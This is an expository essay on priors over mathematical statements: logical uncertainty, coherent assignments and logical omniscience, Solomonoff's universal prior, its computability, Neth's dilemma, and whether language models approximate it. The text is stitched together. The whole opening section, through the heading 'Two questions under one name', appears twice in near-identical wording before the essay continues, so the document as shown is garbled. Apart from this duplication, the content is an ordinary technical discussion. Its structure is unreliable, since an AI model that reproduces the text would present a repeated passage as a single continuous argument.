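# Solomonoff Induction as a Model for Prior Probabilities over Mathematical Statements

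## Probabilities for mathematical statements, and two ways to look for them

A prior over mathematical statements is a rule that gives each statement a probability before anyone has proved or refuted it. Such probabilities can be sensible even though nothing in mathematics happens by chance. For example, the digit of pi 10^100 places after the decimal point is fixed, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so a person offered a bet that it is a 7 would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that people are content with this answer even though mathematicians have never proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in pi. Similar estimates are common in number theory. Before anyone tries any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number of about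 a hundred digits.

Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, define the state of mind behind such bets as uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. Thinking can remove this uncertainty, whereas ordinary uncertainty requires observation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we could get the answer by thinking for long enough.

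The standard theory of probability handles the second situation badly. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who followed the theory exactly would have to compute the remote digit of pi before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking, who took up Savage's problem in 1967, pointed out that the problem is not specific to pi, because the theory requires people to act on every logical implication of what they know.

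### Sentences, proofs and models

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false, such as "7 is prime". "x is prime" is not a sentence because x has no specified value. *Axioms* are sentences accepted without proof. The usual axioms for the whole numbers are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), which include "for every x, x + 0 = x". A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. For example, 1 + 1 = 2 can be proved in a few lines from the axioms for addition. The last line of a proof is a *theorem*. "There is no largest prime" is a theorem of PA.

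A *model* is a mathematical structure in which all the chosen axioms are true, and most sets of axioms have many models. The axioms for groups, for example, describe a way of combining two things into a third. The integers with addition are one model of these axioms. The shuffles of three cards are another, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The sentence "the order of combination never matters" is true for the integers but false for the shuffles. Since a theorem is true in every model, the group axioms can neither prove nor refute this sentence, which makes it an *undecidable sentence* for those axioms. Kurt Gödel proved the converse, that a sentence true in every model has a proof. The undecidable sentences are therefore exactly those that are true in some models and false in others.

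Arithmetic has undecidable sentences too, though they are harder to find. Gödel's best-known example is the sentence expressing the consistency of PA. Some models of PA contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the consistency sentence is false in some of these models.

Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by their form, and two forms are especially relevant to priors. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, a checkable fact holds", where checkable means that a computer can settle each case in finite time. Examples are Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the consistency of PA ("no number encodes a proof that 0 = 1"). If a Π1 sentence is false, a search will eventually find a counterexample, and PA can verify it. So a Π1 sentence that PA cannot refute is true of the ordinary whole numbers, whether or not PA can prove it. A Π2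 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable fact holds". An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number x there is a prime y such that y + 2 is also prime. No search can refute this conjecture, because however long the gap since the last pair, there may be another pair further on.

### Coherent assignments

A *coherent assignment* puts probabilities on sentences in such a way that they obey the probability axioms and every theorem gets probability 1. In Yuan's formulation there are three conditions. A trivially true sentence has probability 1. Equivalent sentences have the same probability. And for any sentences A and B,

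P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Other familiar rules follow. If A is a trivial truth, the equation becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. A sentence is also never more probable than what it implies. If A implies B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B), which cannot be more than P(B).

An assignment P that gives probability 1 to the axioms is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure on the models of those axioms (a way of spreading a total weight of 1 over them) such that, for every statement A, P(A) is the probability that A is true in a randomly drawn model. For example, if a coherent assignment over the group axioms gives 0.3 to "the order of combination never matters", then 30% of the weight lies on groups where the order doesn't matter. Yuan somewhat tentatively attributes this theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman, and Garrabrant and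 colleagues trace the formal requirement of coherence to his 1964 work.

One half of the theorem is easy, because every model settles every sentence and the weights of sets of models add up as probabilities should. The other half builds the measure from the probabilities of sentences. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves this half for higher-order logic, a language rich enough to formalise most everyday mathematics. The proof gives the set of models in which a sentence A is true the weight P(A). Two sentences that are true in the same models are equivalent, so no set receives two different weights. Incompatible sentences have sets that do not overlap, so the weights add. Extending this from finite sums to infinite ones requires compactness, which means that an infinite list of sentences has a model if every finite part of it does. It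 follows that if a shrinking sequence of these sets has no model in common, one of the sets is already empty, so the weights fall to zero. A standard extension theorem then gives exactly one measure, provided that the language has only countably many symbols.

Hutter and colleagues interpret the measure as a degree of belief about which model is the intended one. Yuan writes that a coherent assignment for PA represents doubt about which of the many models is the "true" natural numbers.

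On that reading, a provable sentence has probability 1 because it is true in every model. Calculating the distant digit of pi amounts to a very long proof, so a coherent assignment gives the correct digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. This property is called *logical omniscience*. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it with the 87,653rd digit of pi. Suppose that digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and since a sentence is never more probable than its consequences, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

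People are not like this. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who is told how the opponent can force mate. The player already knew how every piece moves and where it stood, but had not put the information together.

A coherent reasoner also cannot learn from a proof. If T is a theorem, then P(T) = 1, so P(A given T) = P(A and T)/P(T) = P(A). David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave an example in the discussion under Yuan's article. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend mentions that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The student thinks there was a 10% chance that the formula would be wrong and still pass this test, so the probability of passing was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%.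 This is a sensible use of Bayes' theorem, but a coherent reasoner cannot do it. Simple algebra settles whether the formula gives the right area for the ring, so the probability that it does was 0 or 1 from the start, as was the probability that the formula is correct.

*Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth*, considers two ways around this problem and finds that neither works. The first is to leave statements that do not follow easily from what is known without probabilities, and only bound them above and below by statements that have them. But those statements would themselves have probability 0 or 1, so the bounds would be almost uninformative. The second is to weaken the probability axioms so that they cover only finite sums, which doesn't help because proofs are finite.

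### Two questions under one name

People use the name "logical prior" for answers to two separate questions, and I think most of the confusion in the subject comes from this.

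## Probabilities for mathematical statements, and two ways to look for them

A prior over mathematical statements is a rule that gives each statement a probability before anyone has proved or refuted it. Such probabilities can make sense even though nothing in mathematics happens by chance. For example, arithmetic fixes the digit of pi 10^100 places after the decimal point, but nobody has the computing power to find it, so someone betting that it is a 7 would sensibly put the chance at about one in ten. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, notes that people are content with this answer even though mathematicians have never proved that the ten digits turn up equally often in pi. Number theorists make similar estimates. Before anyone has tried any divisors, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a number of about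 a hundred digits.

In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski define the state of mind behind such bets as uncertainty about what one's own beliefs imply. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, it can be resolved by thinking alone. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) describe a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. If the input depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin. If the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we could get the answer ourselves by thinking for long enough.

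The standard theory of probability is poorly suited to doubts that thinking alone could remove. The statistician Leonard Savage observed that a person who followed the theory strictly would have to compute a remote digit of pi before betting on it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking, who took up Savage's problem in 1967, pointed out that it extends beyond pi, since under this theory people should act on every logical implication of what they know.

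### Sentences, proofs and models

A *sentence* is a statement in a formal language that is either true or false. "7 is prime" is a sentence, but "x is prime" is not, because x is unspecified. *Axioms* are the sentences we accept as starting points. The usual axioms for the whole numbers are those of Peano arithmetic (PA), which include "for every x, x + 0 = x". A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule. For example, a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 takes a few lines from the axioms for addition. The last line of a proof is a *theorem*. "There is no largest prime" is a theorem of PA.

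A *model* is a mathematical structure in which all the chosen axioms are true, and most sets of axioms have many models. For example, the axioms for groups describe a way of combining two things into a third. The integers with addition are one model of them. The shuffles of three cards are another, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. The order of combination never matters for integers but can matter for shuffles, so the sentence "the order of combination never matters" is true in the first model and false in the second. Since a theorem is true in every model, this sentence can be neither proved nor refuted from the group axioms, which makes it an *undecidable sentence* for those axioms. Kurt Gödel proved the converse, that a sentence true in every model has a proof. The undecidable sentences are therefore exactly those that are true in some models and false in others.

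Arithmetic has undecidable sentences too, though they are harder to find. Gödel's best-known example is the sentence that expresses the consistency of PA. Some models of PA contain extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in some of these the consistency sentence is false.

Logicians classify arithmetical sentences by their form, and two forms are important for priors. A Π1 sentence has the form "for every x, a checkable fact holds", where checkable means that a computer can settle each case in finite time. Examples are Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and the consistency of PA ("no number encodes a proof that 0 = 1"). If a Π1 sentence is false, a search through the cases will eventually find a counterexample, which PA can verify. So a Π1 sentence that PA cannot refute is true of the ordinary whole numbers, whether or not PA can prove it.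 A Π2 sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that a checkable fact holds". An example is the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number x there is a prime y such that y + 2 is also prime. A search through cases cannot refute it, because there may always be another pair beyond the numbers searched so far.

### Coherent assignments

A *coherent assignment* puts probabilities on sentences in such a way that they obey the probability axioms and every theorem gets probability 1. Yuan uses three conditions. A trivially true sentence has probability 1. Equivalent sentences have the same probability. And for any sentences A and B,

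P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Other familiar rules follow. If A is a trivial truth, the equation becomes P(B) + P(not B) = 1. If A implies B, then "A and not B" is a contradiction and has probability 0, so P(A) = P(A and B), which cannot be more than P(B).

An assignment that gives probability 1 to the axioms is coherent exactly when there is a probability measure on the models of those axioms (a way of spreading a total weight of 1 over them) such that P(A) is the probability that A is true in a model drawn at random from that measure. If a coherent assignment over the group axioms gives 0.3 to "the order of combination never matters", then 30% of the weight lies on groups where the order doesn't matter. Yuan somewhat tentatively attributes this theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace the formal requirement of coherence to his 1964 work.

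One half of the theorem, getting probabilities on sentences from a measure on models, is easy, because every model settles every sentence and the weights of sets of models add up as probabilities should. The other half builds the measure from the probabilities. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, do this for higher-order logic, a language rich enough to formalise everyday mathematics. For each sentence A, they give the weight P(A) to the set of models in which A is true. Two sentences that are true in the same models are equivalent, so no set receives two different weights. Incompatible sentences have sets that do not overlap, so the weights add. To extend this from finite sums to infinite ones, they use compactness, which says that if every finite part of an infinite list of sentences has a model, then the whole list has one. Consequently,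 if a shrinking sequence of these sets has no model in common, one of the sets must already be empty, so the weights fall to zero as a measure requires. A standard extension theorem then gives exactly one measure, provided that the language has only countably many symbols.

Hutter and colleagues interpret the measure as a degree of belief about which model is the intended one. According to Yuan, a coherent assignment of probabilities for PA represents uncertainty about which of its many models is the "true" natural numbers.

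A coherent assignment gives every provable sentence probability 1, because a provable sentence is true in every model and so gets all of the weight. Working out a distant digit of pi amounts to a very long proof, so the correct digit gets probability 1 and the other nine get probability 0. This is called *logical omniscience*. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate it by supposing that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and since a sentence is never more probable than its consequences, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

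People, however, can know facts without seeing what follows from them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who is told how the opponent can force mate. The player already knew which moves were possible but had not put that information together.

A coherent reasoner also cannot learn from a proof. If T is a theorem, then P(A given T) = P(A and T)/P(T) = P(A). David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave an example in the discussion under Yuan's article. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend mentions that when the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The student had put a 10% chance on the formula being wrong and still passing this test, so the probability of a pass was 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and confidence in the formula rises to 0.5/0.6, or about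 83%. This is a sensible use of Bayes' theorem, but a coherent reasoner cannot make it. Simple algebra settles whether the formula gives the right area for the ring, so a coherent reasoner would have assigned that a probability of 0 or 1 from the start, and would have done the same for the formula itself.

*Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a post on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth*, considers and rejects some ways around this problem. One is to assign no probabilities to statements that don't follow easily from what we know, and only bracket them between statements that do have probabilities. But the bracketing statements would themselves have probability 0 or 1, so the brackets would be of little use. Weakening the probability axioms to cover only finite sums doesn't help either, because proofs are finite.

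### Two questions under one name

The name "logical prior" covers answers to two separate questions, and most of the confusion in the subject comes from mixing them. The first is what probability to give an undecidable sentence, such as the consistency of PA for someone who accepts only PA. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score*, a forum post that proposes a logical prior, treats this as picking a model at random when the axioms leave some sentences undecided. The second is what probability to give a sentence that has a proof or refutation nobody has found yet, such as a claim about the distant digit of pi.

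A coherent assignment can answer only the question about undecidable sentences. Its probabilities change when the reasoner accepts a new axiom. In Yuan's example, someone who starts from PA and comes to believe that PA is consistent will drop every model in which the consistency sentence is false. Proving a new theorem doesn't change the probabilities, though it should when we are uncertain about undiscovered proofs. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, but a coherent reasoner's confidence would not have changed.

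The approaches also assign probability to different objects. The discussion around *Questions of Reasoning Under Logical Uncertainty*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shorter than a googol (10^100) symbols. The program will report either that it found one or that there is none. One of these reports is logically impossible, and we don't know which. A reasoner who considers both possible gives probability to a description that fits no model, so a measure on models is unsuitable.

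In practice the questions are hard to separate, because we can't tell by looking at Goldbach's conjecture which of them it raises. It may be provable, refutable or undecidable in PA, and no algorithm sorts sentences into these classes. A coherent prior assigns the conjecture probability 1 if PA proves it and 0 if PA refutes it. The probability can lie in between only if the conjecture is undecidable, and then it describes a spread of models and has nothing to do with the evidence. It is therefore a mistake to read it as the kind of probability mathematicians have in mind when they call a conjecture likely.

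It isn't obvious that undecidable sentences need coherent probabilities. The usual argument for coherence is a Dutch book, a set of bets that a reasoner would accept one by one and that together lose money for certain. Suppose that a reasoner will sell, for 0.3 each, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true and another that pays 1 if A is false. A bookmaker buys both for 0.6 and collects 1. But if A is undecidable and the tickets pay only on proof, neither ever pays, so the bookmaker has no sure profit. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* concludes that bets of this kind justify only sub-additivity, which requires that the probabilities of two incompatible sentences not add up to more than the probability that one or the other holds. Many incoherent assignments also meet this condition. Models of PA provide a better reason for coherence. In the exchange about MIRI's paper, a reply defending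 it describes a reasoner who has one particular model of PA in mind, cannot compute which one it is, and wants a prior. Exactly one of A and "not A" is true in that model, whether or not either is ever proved.

### Top-down and bottom-up

There are two ways to look for a prior. In the *top-down approach*, researchers define the whole prior by the properties it should have and consider computation afterwards. Hutter and colleagues, for example, list the properties they want (such as that the prior should agree with the reasoner's knowledge, and that observed cases should be able to confirm a general law), state them as mathematical conditions, and prove that some assignment meets them. In the *bottom-up approach*, researchers start with a reasoner that has limited information and time, and ask what probabilities it should assign. Garrabrant and colleagues, for example, consider a reasoner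 that receives theorems from a slow process of deduction and must give good probabilities before the proofs arrive. The digits of pi are again the standard test. In MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the 10% probability for a distant digit comes from observing, without proof, that the digits tend to be evenly spread.

The model for the top-down approach is Solomonoff's universal prior over bit sequences, which weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length and which no computer can calculate exactly. Top-down work risks choosing a good ideal that puts almost no constraint on a reasoner still approaching it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of two claims about a program, that it outputs 0 on a certain input and that it outputs 1. A reasoner could be certain of both until the program finishes, then correct itself, and still have perfectly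 coherent beliefs in the limit. Bottom-up work starts without an ideal, so it is unclear what would count as success, as Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge before listing the properties that people have asked for. In the reply defending MIRI's paper, the writer prefers to start from desirable limits, grants that one could come from the other direction, and expects that the prior and its approximation will have to be developed together.

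### Grades of computability

How far an ideal prior can guide a real reasoner depends on how much of it can be computed. A prior is *computable* if some program can take any sentence and any margin of error and return the sentence's probability to within that margin. The program may take a very long time, but when it stops, its answer is known to be within the margin. No coherent assignment over PA is computable in this sense.

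A prior is *approximable* if some computation converges to each of its probabilities, though one may never know how close it has come. For example, a procedure can guess that Goldbach's conjecture is true, test the even numbers one by one, and switch its guess to "false" if it finds a counterexample. Its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but if the conjecture is true, the procedure never shows that they have settled. The same method works for every Π1 sentence, but no computation's guesses settle on the right answer for every Π2 sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of forum posts, classes the Demski prior as approximable. This prior is also coherent, and it gives a sentence the probability that the sentence ends up in a theory that grows by random additions which keep the theory consistent. The probabilities that the logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues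 assign on any particular day are computable, but the coherent beliefs they approach are only approximable.

Below this are priors that mathematicians have only proved to exist. Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a model of a special kind, roughly one in which every false general claim has a counterexample that the language can name. They choose such a model for each sentence and give the model for the sentence in place i the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second gets 1/6, and all the weights add up to 1. The resulting prior is coherent, gives every sentence on the list a positive probability, and satisfies the Gaifman condition, which ties the probability of a general claim to those of its instances. The proof takes half a page, but it gives no method for drawing up the list or choosing the models, so it can't be used to construct the prior. Garrabrant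 and colleagues also cite a result by Sawin and Demski that the prior has no computable approximation.

Hutter and colleagues call this a particularly simple construction, and it is a construction as mathematicians ordinarily use the word. Others would call it *nonconstructive*, which is strictly correct because no procedure produces the prior or even approximates it. But people who write about logical priors often call anything that is not computable "nonconstructive". That usage would put Solomonoff's universal prior, which a computation can approximate from below, in the same class as a prior that no computation can approximate.

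## Solomonoff induction and the uses of an uncomputable ideal

Ray Solomonoff proposed his prior in 1964 as a general method for predicting from data. The data are a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the task is to give a probability for the next bit. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that one can turn any problem of inductive inference into sequence prediction, and some researchers have treated the truth values of mathematical sentences as such a sequence.

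### From programs to predictions

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and let it print its output one bit at a time without erasing anything. Now toss a coin repeatedly and feed it the results as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the sequence x. A particular program p that is |p| bits long comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

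The sum leaves out any program that begins with a shorter one that already prints x, which avoids double counting. The probability that the bit a follows the sequence x is then M(xa)/M(x).

For example, suppose that only two programs had outputs beginning with 010101. One is 10 bits long and alternates forever. The other is 13 bits long and prints 010101 followed by 1s forever. Then M(010101) = 2^(−10) + 2^(−13). Only the alternating program continues with a 0, so the probability of a 0 is 2^(−10)/(2^(−10) + 2^(−13)) = 8/9. If the next bit is a 1 instead, it rules out the alternating program, and the longer program gets all the weight. On a real universal computer, infinitely many programs contribute to these sums.

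Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing any more. Such a program can add to M(x) without adding to M(x0) or M(x1), so these two can sum to less than M(x). A probability measure would require them to sum to exactly M(x), so M is only a semimeasure.

### Dominance and the error bound

The important property of M is *dominance*. Let μ be a computable source, which is a rule for producing bits, perhaps with some randomness, whose probabilities a program can calculate. A fair coin is one example and the binary digits of pi are another. Some program turns coin tosses into a sequence with the probabilities of μ. If the universal computer needs k bits of code to run that program, a random input starts with this code with probability 2^(−k), and the rest of the input then produces x with probability μ(x). So for every sequence x, however long,

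M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) · μ(x).

*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the constant explicitly. For a source with a 10-bit code, M(x) is always at least 1/1024 of the true probability.

Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest such code, the description length of μ. Solomonoff's theorem says that if we take the squared difference between M's probability of a 0 and the true probability at each step, and add these up over the whole infinite sequence, the expected total is at most

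(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) states it with an added constant, which allows for slightly different definitions of K(μ).

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the ratio μ(x)/M(x) is never more than 2^K(μ), so its base-2 logarithm is never more than K(μ). The expected value of this logarithm is the sum, over all the predictions so far, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the true probabilities and M's. Each divergence is at least 2/ln 2 times the squared difference between the two probabilities, so the squared differences add up to at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

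For a source with a 10-bit description, the bound is about 3.5. If M's probabilities were off by 0.1 at every step, each step would use up 0.01 of this, so the errors could continue for about 350 steps. Since the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1. However, the theorem doesn't determine when they occur, and a complicated source allows many of them. For example, a source that takes a million bits to describe has a bound of about 350,000. The bound depends on the complexity of the source, so it is low for a fair coin even though the tosses have no pattern.

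Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, cite a similar result for outright guesses. If a predictor that knows μ would make E wrong guesses on average, one that uses M makes at most E plus a term of order √E.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, thinks it is a mistake to credit these results to M's preference for short programs, which many people regard as a formal version of Occam's razor. One can define exactly the same family of priors as weighted averages over a suitable class of sources, without mentioning program length, and the proofs of good prediction use only dominance. If he is right, someone who wants to imitate M for mathematical statements should look for a counterpart of dominance before worrying about simplicity.

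### How far M can be computed

A computer can approximate M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, and each time a program p finishes printing x, it adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total. The total rises towards M(x), but we never know how much is left to add, because a program that has printed nothing for a million years may still print x.

No program can compute M to within a margin chosen in advance. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. Suppose that some program computes M. We can then build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which M gives a probability of at most 1/2. M gives the first t bits of this sequence a probability of at most 2^(−t), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. But the sequence is a computable source, because a program produces it, so by dominance the probability M gives to its first t bits must stay above some fixed positive number. Hilary Putnam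 used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The argument applies to every computable predictor, because for each one there is a computable sequence on which it never does better than a coin toss.

Predictions are harder to approximate than M itself. In the ratio M(x1)/M(x), the numerator and denominator both increase as the computation goes on, so the ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter show that a computation can converge to the ratio, but not from below. Sterkenburg has a simpler proof of the second point. If we could approximate the predictions from below, a program could write 1s until the approximation shows that the probability of another 1 is above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because M learns the computable sequence of all 1s. The program would then write a 0, go back to writing 1s until the probability is again above 1/2,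 write another 0, and so on. Since a program produces this sequence, M's predictions should converge on it. But the sequence contains infinitely many 0s, and M gives each of them a probability below 1/2.

Both M and its predictions are therefore *approximable*. M also has an explicit definition, so it is not *nonconstructive* in the strict sense, as the prior of Hutter and colleagues is. Leike and Hutter regard approximability as the minimum requirement for any ideal model, because no computer could even approach a model that lacked it.

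Repairs to M that look harmless can fail this test. Rescaling the probabilities of the next bit so that they sum to 1 leaves the result approximable, though no longer from below. Another repair is to remove the programs that stop printing, which cause the probabilities to sum to less than 1, but M is approximable partly because it includes them. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal computers, no computation converges to the version without them. This is because "this program prints forever" is a Π2 sentence (for every n there is a time by which the program has printed n bits), and no computation's guesses eventually settle on the right answer for every such sentence.

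Sterkenburg doubts that being approximable in the limit makes M usable. A forecaster has to stop the computation at some point and announce a number. Nobody can follow a stopping rule that no program can carry out, so the announced numbers must come from a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

### Four uses for an ideal nobody can follow

M can be used to show that a property is possible in principle. For example, children seem to learn which sentences their language forbids mainly by hearing sentences that it allows, and it is not obvious how. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (2013) addresses this problem using Solomonoff's theorem, which bounds an ideal learner's total expected prediction error. A learner who kept expecting forbidden sentences would keep making errors, and the total would eventually exceed the bound. So an ideal learner who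 hears enough of the language will come to respect the restriction, although it may never identify the underlying grammar. This answers the objection that the evidence is too thin for any learner, but it does not settle whether a child has enough computing power to do the same.

The ideal also serves as a benchmark. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, ask how much worse a predictor does if it only comes close to the ideal. Their ideal averages over all computable sources with weights proportional to 2^(−K(μ)), and they measure closeness by the extra logarithmic loss, η bits, that the approximation incurs on data drawn from this average. The approximation adds at most (ln 2) · η to the squared error when that error is averaged over sources with the same weights. For an individual source, though, it can add an error of the order of η · 2^K(μ).

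The gap between the two results arises because an approximation that fails only in rare situations can score very well against the benchmark overall and still be terrible at a particular task. Suppose a source always starts with a sequence to which the ideal gives a probability of 2^(−20), about one in a million. An approximation could copy the ideal everywhere else but guess fifty-fifty for 10,000 steps after that opening. Because the opening is so rare, this adds less than 0.01 bits to the average loss. On this source, however, the opening always occurs, and the 10,000 guesses add 5,000 to the total squared error (1/2 per guess, because Li and Teng count the error on both symbols). By the same count, the ideal's total for a source with a 20-bit description is at most about 14.

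People also use M as a template, simplifying its definition until a computer can handle it. The obvious way is to limit the length and running time of the programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes a less direct method, which trains neural networks to predict data generated by programs on universal computers, in the hope that the networks will learn to predict as M does. Other versions keep only the general idea. For example, *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025) describes using language models to help rank hypotheses by their simplicity and consistency with the data. Solomonoff's theorems do not automatically apply to such designs, so tests or new proofs are needed to show how well they work.

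Finally, M is convenient in proofs, which can ignore time and memory and often need only the inequality that expresses dominance, as in the proof of the error bound above. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper about agents that learn while interacting with one another, derives accurate prediction of every computable source as a corollary of a more general result about weighted averages. Such proofs can also suggest what to try when resources are limited. Garrabrant and colleagues adapted the idea of pooling all programs of some kind to develop logical induction.

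### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that defenders of M answer its two best-known problems with replies that are incompatible.

One problem is that M depends on the choice of universal computer. With most programming languages, "print 0s forever" is a shorter program than "print ten 0s and then 1s forever". But one could design a language in which the second program is shorter, and after ten 0s the resulting prior could favour a 1. The usual reply is that the difference disappears with enough data. Any universal computer can imitate any other, so the two priors dominate each other. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that, with probability 1 according to either prior, their predictions converge. (Probability 1 leaves room for exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never come together.)

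The other problem is that nobody can compute M. The usual reply is that computable approximations exist, and we can improve them by raising the limits on program length and running time.

Neth objects that the approximations need not converge with each other. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. If one approximation gives positive probability to a sequence that another rules out in this way, the two don't dominate each other, and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

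Two priors can lead to different predictions no matter how much data is observed. Suppose one prior divides its weight between a fair coin and "0s forever", and another divides its weight between a fair coin and "0 and 1 alternating forever". If the data are all 0s, the first prior soon gives probability close to 1 to the next bit being 0. The second rules out the alternating sequence after two bits, and from then on gives probability 1/2 to the next bit being 0.

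A defender of M therefore has to choose between M itself, which guarantees convergence but which no person or machine can use, and approximations, which lose that guarantee. With approximations, the choice of universal computer and the choice of limits may both affect our predictions forever. We could accept only approximations that converge with one another, but these would all have to give probability zero to the same sequences, including some computable ones. We would then lose the attraction of M, which was that it assumed nothing about the source except that it was computable.

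The mathematics is not in dispute, so the possible replies concern what we want M for. A defender might say that M is their real prior and that approximations are only tools for working out what it implies, much as a calculator displays a rounded value of pi. But it is hard to see what would make an uncomputable prior the real prior of a person with a finite brain, when some computable prior fits everything they do. The comparison with pi is also too generous, because we know how far off a calculator's value can be, but nobody can know this in general for approximations of M's predictions.

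Before Neth, Rathmanner and Hutter offered a broader defence. They think that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising induction, and that his solution is valuable as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. They also compare induction with deduction, matching M to set theory, in which one can formulate all of mathematics, and universal induction to a universal theorem prover. I don't think this comparison answers Neth, even though no algorithm decides what follows from the axioms of set theory either, and mathematicians use those axioms anyway. A theorem prover that stops early has still proved the theorems it found, whereas a computation of M's prediction that stops early gives a number that may be far too high or far too low, with no indication of which.

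Sterkenburg, writing in 2026, takes the defence seriously but is unconvinced. He compares it to work in epistemology on norms that no real person could satisfy but that people can try to approach. He finds the advice to approach M too weak to be useful. It gives no way to choose a universal computer or to judge which of two approximations is better in the near future, and every computable approximation lacks the universal reliability that made M attractive. He thinks this leaves little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather people examined the unavoidable assumptions in their methods.

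The results of Li and Teng suggest a more modest response to Neth, whom they do not discuss. Suppose that translating between two universal computers takes at most c bits. A predictor within η bits of the ideal for one computer then has an average extra error of the order of c + 4^c · η when we weight the sources according to the other. This error doesn't depend on the length of the sequence, so the choice of computer adds only limited error to a sufficiently good approximation. But the approximation has to be very close. If c is 10, then 4^c is about a million, and η has to be around a millionth before its contribution becomes small.

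Li and Teng prove that any predictor within a finite distance η of the ideal over an unlimited sequence has a finite total error on every computable source. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can achieve this, so none is within any finite distance of the ideal. For predictors we can run, such guarantees make sense only up to some fixed length. Someone who is content with good predictions for the next million bits can accept this limit and escape the dilemma, but must give up the claim that the choice of universal computer eventually stops mattering.

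Neth's argument therefore rules out M as a universal prior that everyone could adopt in practice, but it has little effect on M's other uses. The result about language learning and proofs about M require no approximation. Using M as a benchmark or a template requires choosing a universal computer, but one can make that choice openly, as with any other modelling assumption.

### Do language models approximate M?

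Wan and Mei claim that training a large language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. For any text x, they build a program that combines the model, a compressed version of x that the model can decode, and a random seed that the model uses to continue the text. A better model compresses x into fewer bits, which makes the program shorter and increases its weight. Summing these weights over all seeds gives a lower bound on M(x), the prior's value for x, and this bound rises as training improves the model.

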